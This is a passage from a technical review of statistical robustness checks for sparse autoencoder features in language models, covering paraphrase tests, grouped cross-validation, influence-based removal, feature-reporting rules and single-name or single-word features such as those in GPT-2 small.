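The conscientiousness and extraversion features passed easily, but the openness feature was only 15 sentences above the threshold. The neuroticism feature was active on about a fifth fewer high-trait sentences after paraphrasing, so it may depend partly on the original wording.

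Paraphrasing tests only whether a feature depends on the wording that the paraphrase changes. The agreeableness feature is most active on words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", and in one published example the paraphrase replaces "kindness and hope" with "compassion and optimism". The feature's success on the new sentences is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one word, but it could still be responding to a group of words related to kindness rather than to agreeableness as a trait.

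The conscientiousness feature is a harder case. It is active mostly on full stops, which were among its three strongest tokens in nearly every high-trait sentence where it was active. But it was active on only 20 of the 500 paraphrased low-trait sentences, so it must also depend on something earlier in the sentence, though not necessarily on conscientiousness. In one pair, the high-trait person carefully organises tasks to meet a deadline and the low-trait person procrastinates. A feature that distinguished competent behaviour from failure would pass the test on both the original and the paraphrase, because the paraphrasing model was instructed to preserve the difference in meaning. A better test would include low-trait reactions that turn out well, such as a successful improvisation.

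Zhang and colleagues report the repeated search only for the five features they had already chosen, so readers can't tell how many other candidates dropped out or how many new ones would have entered. The check also covers only the features' activity, not the effect of steering with them. One feature for conscientiousness was active on 88.4 percent of high-trait sentences and 9.6 percent of low-trait ones, yet steering with it barely changed the model's answers.

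A failure is harder to interpret when researchers replace prompts with paraphrases than when they remove prompts, because removal leaves the remaining prompts unchanged. If a feature fails on paraphrases, it may have depended on the original wording, or the paraphrases may have lost the meaning it responds to. Researchers should therefore have people check that the paraphrases mean the same as the original prompts.

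### Grouped cross-validation

Groups also matter when researchers hold out prompts to test a prediction method. Ordinary cross-validation assigns prompts to folds at random, so near-duplicates can end up in both the training and test sets. The method can then do well on a held-out prompt because it was trained on almost the same one. Grouped cross-validation avoids this by keeping each group in one fold.

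Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, left out groups of prompts when studying how language models react to errors in their own written reasoning. They altered one step in a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They then trained probes on the model's activations around the altered step to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. A single question could produce up to 15 continuations, so they put all the continuations from a question in the same fold. The best probe for detecting whether the model would follow the error was 86.2 percent accurate. Accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points when they assigned continuations to folds without regard to the question, which suggests that the probes' accuracy did not depend on training on other continuations of the same question.

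This reassurance applies only to questions. Jia and Mu first labelled the continuations with simple rules, and a probe trained on those labels was 99.9 percent accurate at distinguishing the three reactions. With more careful labels from a language model, the accuracy fell to 75.0 percent. The rules made systematic mistakes that depended on how the researchers altered the step. For example, some of the altered text contained words that the rules counted as signs of self-correction. Grouping by question can't expose such mistakes, because every fold contains the same kinds of alteration. Holding out one kind of alteration at a time might have exposed them.

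### Searching for the most damaging set

In all these methods, the researcher either chooses the groups or leaves them to chance. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* by Broderick, Giordano and Meager instead describes how to search for the small set of observations whose removal would change a result the most. Their approximation requires only one pass through the data.

They give each observation a weight, which is 1 if the observation is present and 0 if it is absent, and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight moves away from 1. This rate is the observation's influence, ψ_i. If the result on the full data is φ, the result without a set S is approximately

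φ − (sum of ψ_i over S)

The most damaging set of a given size therefore contains the observations whose influence most supports the result. The search adds observations to the set, starting with the most supportive, until the predicted result without them crosses the chosen threshold. Broderick and colleagues report the share of the data this takes, then recompute the result without the set to confirm the prediction.

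For a feature's mean effect, the influence of prompt i is (x_i − m)/n. In the example at the start of this section, each near-duplicate has an influence of (0.5 − 0.1)/10, or 0.04. The approximation predicts a mean of 0.06 without one of them and 0.02 without both, while the true values are 0.056 and zero. It identifies the two prompts that matter, but underestimates how much the mean falls because it doesn't account for the smaller number of prompts left.

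The approximation is more useful for scores that are not simple means. For Cohen's d, a prompt's influence must include its effect on the standard deviation as well as on the two group means. For a probe, it must also include how the trained weights would change without that prompt. The sparse autoencoder usually needs no such adjustment, because researchers train it on other text and leave it fixed.

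The search needs an extra step for a ranked list, because a rank changes in jumps and has no useful rate of change. If the list keeps the top 100 features, the researcher can instead search for the prompts whose removal would close the gap in score between the 100th and 101st features. Removing those prompts might also move a lower-ranked feature above both, so the researcher should then repeat the whole selection without them.

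The metric has the same weakness as the ordinary leave-one-out check if it counts prompts that belong together as separate observations. In the keys audit, a researcher would have to remove roughly 25 of the 300 prompts, or 8 percent, before a detector of the word "keys" stopped being significant. The result would look fairly robust even though it depends on one word. Giving each group a single weight fixes this. To a first approximation, a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, so the researcher can search over groups without calculating anything new.

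A damaging set can be small even when no prompts are unusual. Suppose a feature's effects on 10,000 prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.027 standard deviations. The mean is 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is statistically significant, but removing the 100 largest effects brings it down to about zero. This result is fragile because the average effect is tiny compared with the variation between prompts. To check whether a few unusual prompts are responsible instead, a researcher can compare the size of the damaging set with the size expected from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

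Reading the prompts in the damaging set may also reveal something they share that the researcher had not thought to test. In the keys audit, nearly all of the first prompts on such a list for the detector would have contained "keys". The researcher could then have removed every prompt with that word, including those the search had not selected.

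## Rules that decide which features are reported

After recomputing a feature's score without particular items, researchers still have to decide whether to report the feature. They usually apply numerical rules, such as a minimum number of prompts on which the feature must be active. Two papers from 2026 describe their rules in enough detail for a reader to work out what kinds of feature could pass.

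### Five rules for multiple-choice questions

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features behind a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They studied two sizes of Gemma 3, using existing sparse autoencoders and eight datasets on subjects from school science to medicine. They wrote up to 12 prompts per question by combining three templates with up to four answer orders. They also had the model respond with a letter alone, with an explanation before the letter, or with an explanation after it.

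They recorded each feature's activity at several positions, such as the question, the answer options and the last token of the prompt. A setting is one combination of dataset, model, layer, autoencoder, way of responding and position. In each setting, they trained six linear models on the features' activity to predict whether the answer was wrong or how sure the model was. The features with the largest coefficients, up to 100 per linear model, became candidates. Each candidate had to satisfy five rules.

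| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Active on at least 100 prompts in one setting | A link with errors that comes from a handful of prompts |
| Evidence from at least two datasets | Features that matter only for one dataset's subject or format |
| Sign consistency of at least 0.60 | Features that predict errors in some settings and correct answers in others |
| Active on less than 95 percent of prompts in every setting | Features that are almost always active |
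| Artifact risk of at most 0.80 | Features that track the answer's letter, the template, the order of the answers, or the topic and length of the text |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept two pools of candidates. One used positions that anyone can find in the prompt or the model's explanation. The other, called the "oracle" pool, used the text of the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer, which a researcher can locate only by knowing which answer is correct.

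| Step | Ordinary pool | Oracle pool |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 81,304 | 48,888 |
| Passed all five rules | 2,205 | 1,100 |
| Highest-ranked | 300 | 300 |
| Chosen for intervention | 55 | 22 |

The last step used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a feature's activity by how well its direction lines up with the difference between the outputs for the correct letter and the strongest wrong letter. Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept features that pointed strongly and consistently towards one of the two letters, and some with large effects in both directions.

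Only 2.7 percent of the ordinary candidates passed the five rules, but rules that look strict can still let through a feature supported by very little evidence.

### What could pass the rules

One hundred prompts can come from as few as nine questions, because each question may appear 12 times in a setting. A feature also has to meet the rule in only one setting. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues later intervened on the features, they used up to ten active test prompts per feature and setting. At the last token of the prompt, they found an average of only 6.8 such prompts, so many of the features were active on fewer than ten test prompts there, and a single question could have supplied all of the prompts for such a feature.

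The two-dataset rule counts datasets without requiring much from each. A feature's evidence from one linear model is

Q / log₂(r + 1)

where r is the feature's rank by coefficient and Q is a measure, between 0 and 1, of how well the linear model predicts on validation prompts. For a yes-or-no target, Q is twice the amount by which the AUROC exceeds 0.5. The top feature in a model with an AUROC of 0.9 receives 0.8, and the hundredth feature in a model with an AUROC of 0.51 receives 0.003. A feature with these two pieces of evidence, from different datasets, would satisfy the rule even though one dataset supplied more than 99 percent of its total.

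The sign rule measures whether the pieces of evidence point the same way:

c = |Σ s| / Σ |s|

Each s is one piece of evidence, with the sign of its coefficient. If all the pieces have equal weight, a c of 0.60 means that 80 percent of them have the same sign, which matches the level of agreement that Mei and Ma required across their ways of changing a prompt. But the pieces are not independent, because four of the six linear models have closely related targets, such as wrong against correct answers and low against high confidence in the correct one. Suppose a feature has four positive pieces from one dataset and one negative piece from another. With equal weights, c is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.60, so the feature passes both the sign rule and the two-dataset rule even though the two datasets give it opposite signs. Recomputing the evidence without each dataset in turn would reveal this conflict.

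Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave every feature four scores, one for each kind of artifact in the table, and converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in that setting. A feature's artifact risk is the highest of its four percentiles, and the feature fails if its risk exceeds 0.80 in any contributing setting. They stress that this is a relative score, not a probability of contamination. About a fifth of the features in a setting will therefore fail on each score even if all of them are nearly free of artifacts, and features that depend heavily on the answer's letter can pass if enough others depend on it more.

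Percentiles based on the scores for the answer's letter and for the answer order would also be close to arbitrary at the question itself. Gemma processes text from left to right, and all three templates put the question before the answers. Activity on the question therefore cannot depend on the order of the answers, so those scores have nothing to measure there.

Requiring a low risk in every setting also makes the rule harder to pass for features that contribute in many settings, because they have more opportunities to fail. If the four percentiles were independent, a feature would have a 41 percent chance of passing in one setting and a 17 percent chance of passing in two. Real scores are correlated, so these figures are only illustrative.

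Even among the 55 features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose from the ordinary pool, 26 were tagged as possible artifacts or as having a recognisable semantic pattern.

### How the survivors fared

Nourbakhsh and colleagues intervened on one feature at a time, on test prompts they had not used for selection. They set the feature to zero, set it to its average, or increased it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the change in the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features that were active on the test prompts.

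The table combines interventions on the question and on the answer options. A pair is one feature tested on one prompt at one position, and each pair received all five interventions. The last row is calculated from the published rates and counts.

| | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8,256 | 5,709 |
| Mean absolute change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Interventions that corrected a wrong answer | 35 | 8 |
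| As a share of interventions on wrong answers | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Pairs with at least one correction | 14 | 8 |
| As a share of pairs with a wrong answer | about 0.38% | about 0.29% |

The selected features corrected wrong answers at more than three times the rate of random features, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero. But when a selected feature corrected an answer, it did so under two or three of the five interventions on average, while each random feature did so under only one. If each pair of feature and answer is counted once, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and 14 corrections by selected features against 8 by random ones are too few to establish a difference. The selected features' corrections worked under more of the interventions, but there is little evidence that these features could correct more answers.

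The 14 pairs may also involve fewer than 14 questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested each feature on the prompts where it was most active, and they do not report requiring these prompts to come from different questions. A feature's activity on the question does not depend on the order of the answers, so the prompts where it is most active will often be one question with its answers rearranged.

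Other results were weaker. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features moved the margin by 0.154, less than the 0.237 for random features. Once Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of each intervention and other differences, the selected features had a clear advantage only on the answer options. They also found no evidence that the selected features' effects kept the same direction across templates and answer orders more often than random features' effects did. Their sign rule had applied to the coefficients of linear models, and the consistency of those coefficients did not carry over to the effects of interventions.

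Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false statements, and found that 679 of the 711 features it used exceeded the limit on artifact risk in every setting where HalluSAE had selected them. At the last token, HalluSAE's features moved the margin by 1.760 on average, about 11 times as much as the study's selected features, though they did not correct significantly more wrong answers. The artifact rule therefore excludes many of the features that most influence the output. This is appropriate when making a claim about what causes errors, but would be a mistake when searching for any features that influence the answer.

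### Four labels in a study of phone traffic

Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026), in *From Packets to Patterns*, put each significant result into one of four categories and list the results they discarded. They study human behaviour rather than a language model's. They trained a small transformer to fill in missing hours in records of students' encrypted phone traffic, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. The autoencoder's features correspond to patterns of phone use such as afternoon messaging. The outcomes are sleep disturbance, stress and loneliness, which the students reported in weekly surveys. The analysis covered 25 students and 124 surveys.

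For every feature and outcome, Mahmood and colleagues fitted the regression

outcome = b₀ + b_B × (student's average − overall average) + b_W × (this week − student's average)

in which both differences are in standard deviations of the feature's activity. The coefficient b_B shows whether students with more of a pattern report, say, more stress than other students. The coefficient b_W shows whether a student reports more stress in weeks with more of the pattern than is usual for that student.

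Before fitting the regressions, the researchers removed features whose 50 strongest windows of activity came from fewer than 40 percent of the 25 students. A feature could therefore pass with windows from only ten students, one of whom could supply 41 of the 50. The rule left 70 features and 210 feature-outcome pairs, of which 18 were significant after correction for multiple testing.

Mahmood and colleagues then classified the 18 pairs by two measures. Error reduction measures how much the regression lowers the typical prediction error compared with always predicting the overall mean. Sign consistency is meant to measure whether the feature's effect has a reliable direction.

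| Verdict | Error reduction above 0.5% | Sign consistency above 60% | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | yes | yes | 14 |
| Unstable | yes | no | 4 |
| Redundant | no | yes | 0 |
| Noise | no | no | 0 |

They treat only the Robust pairs, which involve 12 features, as primary findings.

Mahmood and colleagues assign the verdict "Robust" without using their leave-one-out check. For that check, they refitted the regression for each of the 18 pairs, leaving out one student at a time, and looked at whether the effect kept its direction and stayed significant. They conclude that no single participant drives the associations, but they publish no refitted values for individual pairs, so a pair could be Robust by their definition and still depend on one student.

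### The meaning of sign consistency

Mahmood and colleagues define sign consistency in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of weeks for which the regression correctly predicts whether the outcome was above or below the overall mean. In the appendix, it is the share of weeks for which the predictions fall on the same side of the mean, whether or not they are correct.

The published values fit the appendix better. Feature c442, which corresponds to focused work in the evening, has a sign consistency of 94 percent for loneliness but reduces the prediction error by only 0.99 percent. A regression that placed 94 percent of weeks on the correct side of the mean would normally reduce the error far more.

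Under the appendix's definition, a high value can be a warning. For c442, about 117 of the 124 predictions would be on one side of the mean and seven on the other. In an ordinary regression, the predictions average to the overall mean, so those seven would have to be about 17 times as far from it, on average, as the other 117. Most of the variation would then come from seven weeks, perhaps from only one or two students. Mahmood and colleagues' method does not force the predictions to average exactly to the mean. A small offset could therefore also put most of them on one side, but that would not be evidence of a reliable effect either.

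The same definition is biased against effects that vary from week to week. A student's deviations from their own average add up to zero, so a within-person effect raises the predictions in some weeks and lowers them in others. If the rises and falls are about equally common, sign consistency will be close to 50 percent and the pair will be Unstable. All four discarded pairs are within-person effects.

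| Discarded feature | Outcome | b_W | Error reduction | Sign consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c175 | Loneliness | −0.36 | 0.86% | 54% |
| c286 | Loneliness | −0.66 | 2.14% | 58% |
| c330 | Loneliness | −0.57 | 2.28% | 52% |
| c501 | Stress | −0.93 | 1.72% | 60% |

Features c286 and c330 reduced the error in predicting loneliness more than four of the five Robust features for that outcome did. Mahmood and colleagues describe the pattern of phone use behind each Robust feature but not behind c286 or c330, so readers cannot tell what kind of behaviour the rule excluded.

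Mahmood and colleagues tried 42 combinations of cut-offs to see how much the verdicts depend on them. The number of Robust pairs ranged from 18 under the most lenient combination to 3 under the strictest. Three pairs were Robust under every combination. Two of them link feature c1 (midday messaging and social media) to sleep disturbance and to stress, and the third links c285, its afternoon counterpart, to stress. Raising only the cut-off for error reduction from 0.5 to 1 percent would remove two of the 14 pairs, including one involving c442, which would miss by 0.01 points.

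A feature that passes at every cut-off could still fail when a single student is left out. Feature c1 was active in about 120 of the 30,848 hours in the data, or 0.4 percent. This activity came from 17 students, but if two or three of them accounted for most of it, changing the cut-offs would not reveal that.

The autoencoder's settings mattered about as much as the cut-offs. Mahmood and colleagues repeated the whole procedure while allowing 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 features to be active at once, and found 4, 18, 14, 5 and 4 Robust pairs respectively. They had chosen 16 before running the statistical analysis.

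### The lack of a common standard

No study of a language model appears to count single-item features and robust features separately, and the field has no common standard for doing so. Saghir comes close by reporting how many features the search selected when each task was left out, but that number can stay the same even when the selected features change.

Some published rules conflict. Nourbakhsh and colleagues reject a feature that is active on at least 95 percent of prompts in any contributing setting. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) requires a feature to be active on at least 98 percent of examples in at least one language, to exclude noisy or idiosyncratic features. If each language were a setting, no feature could pass both rules. The rules suit different aims, since a feature that identifies French should be active on nearly all French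 text, while one that explains errors should not be active on nearly every question.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of features related to refusing requests, selects features by the size of their effect. It takes the 300 features whose activity differs most between two sets of prompts, then discards those whose causal effect on the output is below 0.01. This left 75 to 300 features, depending on the model and autoencoder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rule discarded none. The paper suggests that this model's larger autoencoder contains more directions relevant to refusal, but because every candidate passed, the cut-off also did not distinguish between them.

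### Three rules compared

A reporting rule can require that a feature have a minimum number of supporting items, that it survive the removal of any single item, or that its effects agree in sign across items. The table applies one version of each rule to four invented features, all with a mean effect of 0.10 over eight prompts. Features A, C and D appeared at the start of the report, and F is new. The sign rule ignores prompts where the feature has no effect.

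| Feature | Effects on the eight prompts | At least 4 supporting items | Lowest leave-one-out mean at least 0.05 | At least 80% of effects have the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of 0.80, seven of 0 | rejects (1) | rejects (0) | accepts (1 of 1) |
| C | two of 0.40, six of 0 | rejects (2) | accepts (0.057) | accepts (2 of 2) |
| D | one of 0.66, seven of 0.02 | accepts (8) | rejects (0.02) | accepts (8 of 8) |
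| F | six of 0.15, two of −0.05 | accepts (6) | accepts (0.093) | rejects (6 of 8) |

Requiring a minimum number of supporting items is useful for a claim that a feature matters on many prompts. The rule accepts D because it ignores effect sizes, and it can also accept features that are widespread for an uninteresting reason. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features active in at least four of six languages just before the model's answer. Of the nine it describes, six respond to punctuation between the reasoning and the answer, two to the start of a step or a change of format, and one to words such as "is" that introduce the answer. The number of languages in which these features are active is not, by itself, evidence that they contribute to the reasoning.

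The same kind of rule can prevent one person's data from dominating a result. Mahmood and colleagues excluded gaming traffic before building their features because too few students played games regularly. Only 32 percent of students generated any gaming traffic, and one student accounted for 79 percent of it. If more students had played a little each week, gaming could have met the rule even if that student still supplied most of the traffic.

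Minimum-activity rules remove rare features even when they are reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that the features that stop being active when someone paraphrases a text are concentrated among the rare ones, so a minimum-activity rule would also remove many unreliable features. A rule that required a feature to respond to several names would reject ten features in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) that each respond selectively to one name but remain reliable under paraphrase and affect the model's output.

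Requiring a result to hold after every single removal is right for a claim about an average effect. F passes this test because its two small negative effects hardly change the mean. If the claim is instead that the feature pushes the model's output in one direction on nearly every prompt, those negative effects contradict it, and only the sign rule rejects F.

Signs can easily agree by chance when there are few items. A feature with no real effect and random signs on eight prompts has a 7 percent chance of passing the 80 percent rule in one direction or the other. The chance is 37.5 percent with five prompts and 50 percent with two. A sign rule therefore needs a minimum number of items, and the items must be independent, unlike the overlapping linear models in the multiple-choice audit.

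How a rule treats weights and zeros can also change whether a feature is reported. If prompts with no effect count as disagreement, A and C fail the sign rule, with agreement on one and two of the eight prompts respectively. If each sign is weighted by the size of the effect, as in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' formula, F scores 0.8/1.0, or 0.80, and passes their cut-off of 0.60, although that cut-off corresponds to 80 percent agreement when the effects are equally large.

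### Fixing the cut-off in advance

A researcher who sees the results before setting the cut-off can make almost any chosen feature pass. Suppose the plan was to require 80 percent agreement in sign, but a promising feature agrees on only six prompts out of eight. Lowering the requirement by only five percentage points, to 75 percent, lets it pass. A feature with no real effect then has a 29 percent chance of passing, up from 7 percent. Among 20,000 such features, that is about 5,800 false passes instead of 1,400. A reader who sees only the final rule cannot tell that the researcher chose it to include that feature.

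In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), the researchers tested whether features linked to sentiment were merely detecting emotional words, and they decided in advance which results would count against the features. They would have concluded that the features tracked such words strongly if the average correlation had been at least 0.25 in either direction, but it was 0.063. They would also have treated a classifier that used only a list of words as nearly equal to one that used the features if their accuracies had been within 0.03 of each other, but the gap was 0.132. Both results were far from the thresholds, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact values chosen.

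The researcher has to fix the definition of the score along with the cut-off. In the phone-traffic study, the rule "sign consistency above 60 percent" was incomplete because the two definitions of sign consistency can classify the same pair differently. The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as an item, how to treat prompts with no effect, and whether to recompute a rank or percentile cut-off after each removal.

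One way to choose the cut-off is to shuffle the labels on a separate set of prompts, so that no feature has a real link with the behaviour, and run the complete selection on the shuffled data. The researcher can then set the cut-off at a level that few of these features pass and apply it unchanged to the real analysis. It is still worth trying other cut-offs afterwards, as Mahmood and colleagues did, as long as the main findings are based on the original one.

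### Listing the discarded candidates

Publishing the discarded candidates lets readers check what the rule did. Because Mahmood and colleagues list all 18 significant pairs with both measures, readers can reproduce their counts at other cut-offs and see that the sign rule removed only within-person effects. They could do neither with the 14 Robust pairs alone. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of features for style and emotion, also reports failed candidates and partial successes.

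The list should include the rule each candidate failed. In the multiple-choice audit, 79,099 of the ordinary candidates failed at least one of the five rules, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues don't report how many failed each one. A feature that was active on only 90 prompts failed for lack of evidence and might pass in a larger study, whereas a feature that closely tracks the answer's letter failed because there is evidence against the proposed explanation. The same distinction should be made for candidates that fail after a removal, since the removal may have left too few cases for a fair test, as in the keys audit.

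For a leave-one-out check, a useful entry would list the feature's scores before and after removal, the item whose removal lowered the score most, and the number of items on which the feature was active. With thousands of candidates, the full list belongs in a data file, but the paper can still give the numbers of single-item and robust features. If 20 candidates pass on the full set and 15 of them are single-item features, readers should know that before they interpret the other five. They can also check whether the same prompt was responsible for all 15, which would suggest a problem with that prompt rather than with 15 separate features.

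## Features that serve one name or one word and still matter

A feature can fail a leave-one-out check and still be important, because it may handle only one item. If a model answers "Mary" on some prompts and "Tom" on others, something inside it has to differ between the two cases. When the researcher leaves out the prompts about Mary, all the evidence for a feature that supports only "Mary" disappears, and the matching feature for every other name fails in the same way. The check could then reject every part of a correct explanation. This is the most serious objection to the check, because more prompts and better groups do not remove the problem.

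### One feature for each name

*From Correlation to Cause*, a May 2026 study of GPT-2 small by Caleb Munigety, reports ten such features. Munigety used the same task as the keys audit, with 16 names, seven places and seven objects. He trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on 2,000 of these prompts, using only the activations at the last token, where the model is about to name the recipient. Every name had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer (average strength 30 to 52) and weakly active when the same person was the giver (0 to 7).

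Munigety measured the effect of ablation in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. The margin, here the right name's logit minus the wrong one's, averaged 3.73 before ablation. A margin of m makes the right name e^m times as probable as the wrong one, so 3.73 corresponds to odds of about 42 to 1. Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the margin by an average of 0.89 on prompts whose answer was that feature's name. That would reduce odds of 42 to 1 to about 17 to 1, still in favour of the right name.

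Ablation had essentially no effect on the other prompts. This is weaker evidence of specificity than it may seem, because setting an almost inactive feature to zero changes almost nothing.

The effect repeats across prompts. When Munigety replaced all the places and objects with new ones, the average drop was still 0.79. With a new sentence structure ("it was John who handed a drink to"), the features were nearly as active as before, but the average drop fell to 0.42. For Mary's feature it fell only from 0.92 to 0.74, while for Sid's it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Sid's feature still detects that Sid is the recipient in the new sentences, but it has little influence on the answer.

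Suppose each of the 16 names is the answer equally often. A feature with an effect of 0.89 on its own name's prompts and none elsewhere has a mean effect of 0.056. Leaving out one prompt at a time hardly changes this mean, but leaving out all of that name's prompts reduces it to zero. If each name had such a feature, all 16 would count as single-item features when the item is a name, even though together they would affect every prompt.

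Munigety also ablated up to 15 features together. The margin fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and the right name still scored higher on 98.4 percent of prompts, which he takes as evidence that the model has redundant ways of doing the task. But the features serve different names, so most of them have little effect on any one prompt. When he ablated the ten features one at a time, the margin on prompts with the feature's own name fell by 0.65 on average. If each feature affects one name in 16, ablating all ten should lower the overall margin by about 0.41, and it fell by 0.39. The joint test therefore mostly repeats the single ablations, averaged over all the names. A better test of redundancy would ablate several features that support the same name.

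### Selectivity and causal effect

Munigety found that more selective features tended to have smaller causal effects. He defined selectivity as a feature's average strength when its name is the answer, divided by its average strength when the same name is the giver. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and the drop in margin was −0.56. The last column below, calculated from his published values, shows the correlation among the other nine features when that row's feature is left out.

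| Name | Selectivity | Drop in margin | Correlation without this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 | −0.53 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 | −0.49 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 | −0.56 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 | −0.59 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 | −0.57 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 | −0.58 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 | −0.60 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 | −0.54 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 | −0.54 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 | −0.66 |

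Three features, Sid, Eve and Adam, are together responsible for the negative correlation, though no single feature is. Without them, the correlation among the remaining seven is +0.49. Ten features are also too few to establish a correlation of this size, since the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.10.

One problem is that a ratio exaggerates differences between features that are barely active in the giver role. A feature with a strength of 40 has a selectivity of 80 if its strength in the giver role is 0.5, and 320 if it is 0.125. Ranking the features avoids this and gives a weaker correlation of −0.41.

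The measured drops are also unstable. The drop for Sid's feature is 0.34 in the table, but it was 0.85 when Munigety measured the original prompts again to compare them with new wording. Adam's rose from 0.52 to 0.78, and Mary's fell slightly. Munigety gives no second value for the other seven, but the average rose to 0.89. If those seven all rose by the same amount, the correlation in the second set of measurements would be only about −0.29.

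In these data, high selectivity does not guarantee a large effect. Ranking by selectivity would put Sid's and Eve's features above Jane's, even though Jane's had more than three times their effect in the same measurement.

### Features for single words

Munigety's features all come from one small autoencoder trained on one kind of sentence, so we cannot tell from them whether such features are common. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models for ones that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular". By their main definition, these are rare. GPT-2 small had 364 among 294,912, 331 of them in the first layer.

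For the ablations, Cho and colleagues chose features whose direction closely matches the embedding of one word (the list of numbers the model starts from when it reads that word). This let them compare three families of autoencoders: Gemma Scope (grouped with a similar set for GPT-2), Llama Scope, and BatchTopK, a set from the research community. But the method does not require a feature to be inactive on other words, so some of the features they ablated may also respond to other words.

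One study subtracted each single-word feature's contribution wherever the feature was active in 4,096 passages and measured the change in the logit of that feature's word. As controls, it ablated other features of similar strength from the same autoencoder. It then tested, layer by layer, whether ablating the single-word features lowered the logit more than ablating the controls did. After correction for multiple testing, the difference was significant in 178 of 208 layers. Each test covers a whole layer, so the result does not show what share of individual ablations had a significant effect.

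| Model | Autoencoders | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Features whose word roughly kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
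| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Most of the median effects are tiny. A logit change of −0.002 lowers a word's probability by about 0.2 percent of its value, while the median for Llama 3.1 8B lowers it by up to 31 percent. Some features have much larger effects than the medians. Across the models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58 percent of number features, 38 percent of features for function words such as "the", and 13 percent of proper-noun features. These figures measure only the effect on the feature's own word, so they would not show whether a feature helps the model recall a fact about that word.

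The effect also depends on depth. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the average change in logit grew from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last. Ablations in early layers disrupted the layers after them far more than late ablations did. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features pass information on while late ones shape the output directly. Llama 3.1 8B does not show this growth. Its published layer values average −0.76 in the first quarter and −0.32 in the last.

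The effect of ablating a feature can depend heavily on the choice of autoencoder, even for the same word at the same layer of the same model. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. A researcher who tested only the Gemma Scope feature would have badly underestimated how much a feature for this word can matter.

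The table's last column gives the share of features whose word stayed within about twice the rank it had before ablation, in predictions read directly from the ablated layer. Cho and colleagues call the Llama Scope features "locally redundant" because this share is high. But a word with a large lead can lose 0.37 logits and keep its rank, so a feature can look redundant by rank and still have a substantial effect on the logit.

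Some of the effect may come simply from subtracting a direction that resembles the word. A further test used as controls the features whose directions were closest to the word's embedding, excluding single-word features. At layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, ablating these controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-word features. The single-word features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine such comparisons, so resemblance to the word does not explain the whole effect.

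### Splitting and absorption

A feature can also look specific to one item because the autoencoder has divided a general mechanism in the model among several features. The simpler case is feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an autoencoder with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be what the model uses. Leaving out the prompts with commas would remove all support for the comma feature.

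In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had split "L" into separate upper-case and lower-case features. They detect splits by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature improves the classifier's score by more than a set amount, they count the features as parts of one concept. They do not consider splitting necessarily a problem, since the parts are still easy to identify.

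Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues were the first to describe, is harder to notice. They studied how Gemma 2 2B identifies the first letter of a word. One feature was active on most words that start with S but silent on "short", although the model can spell "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. They then removed from that feature's direction the part that represents "starts with S", which they had located with a separate probe. Ablating the rest had no significant effect, so the feature for "short" had been supplying the general information about the first letter.

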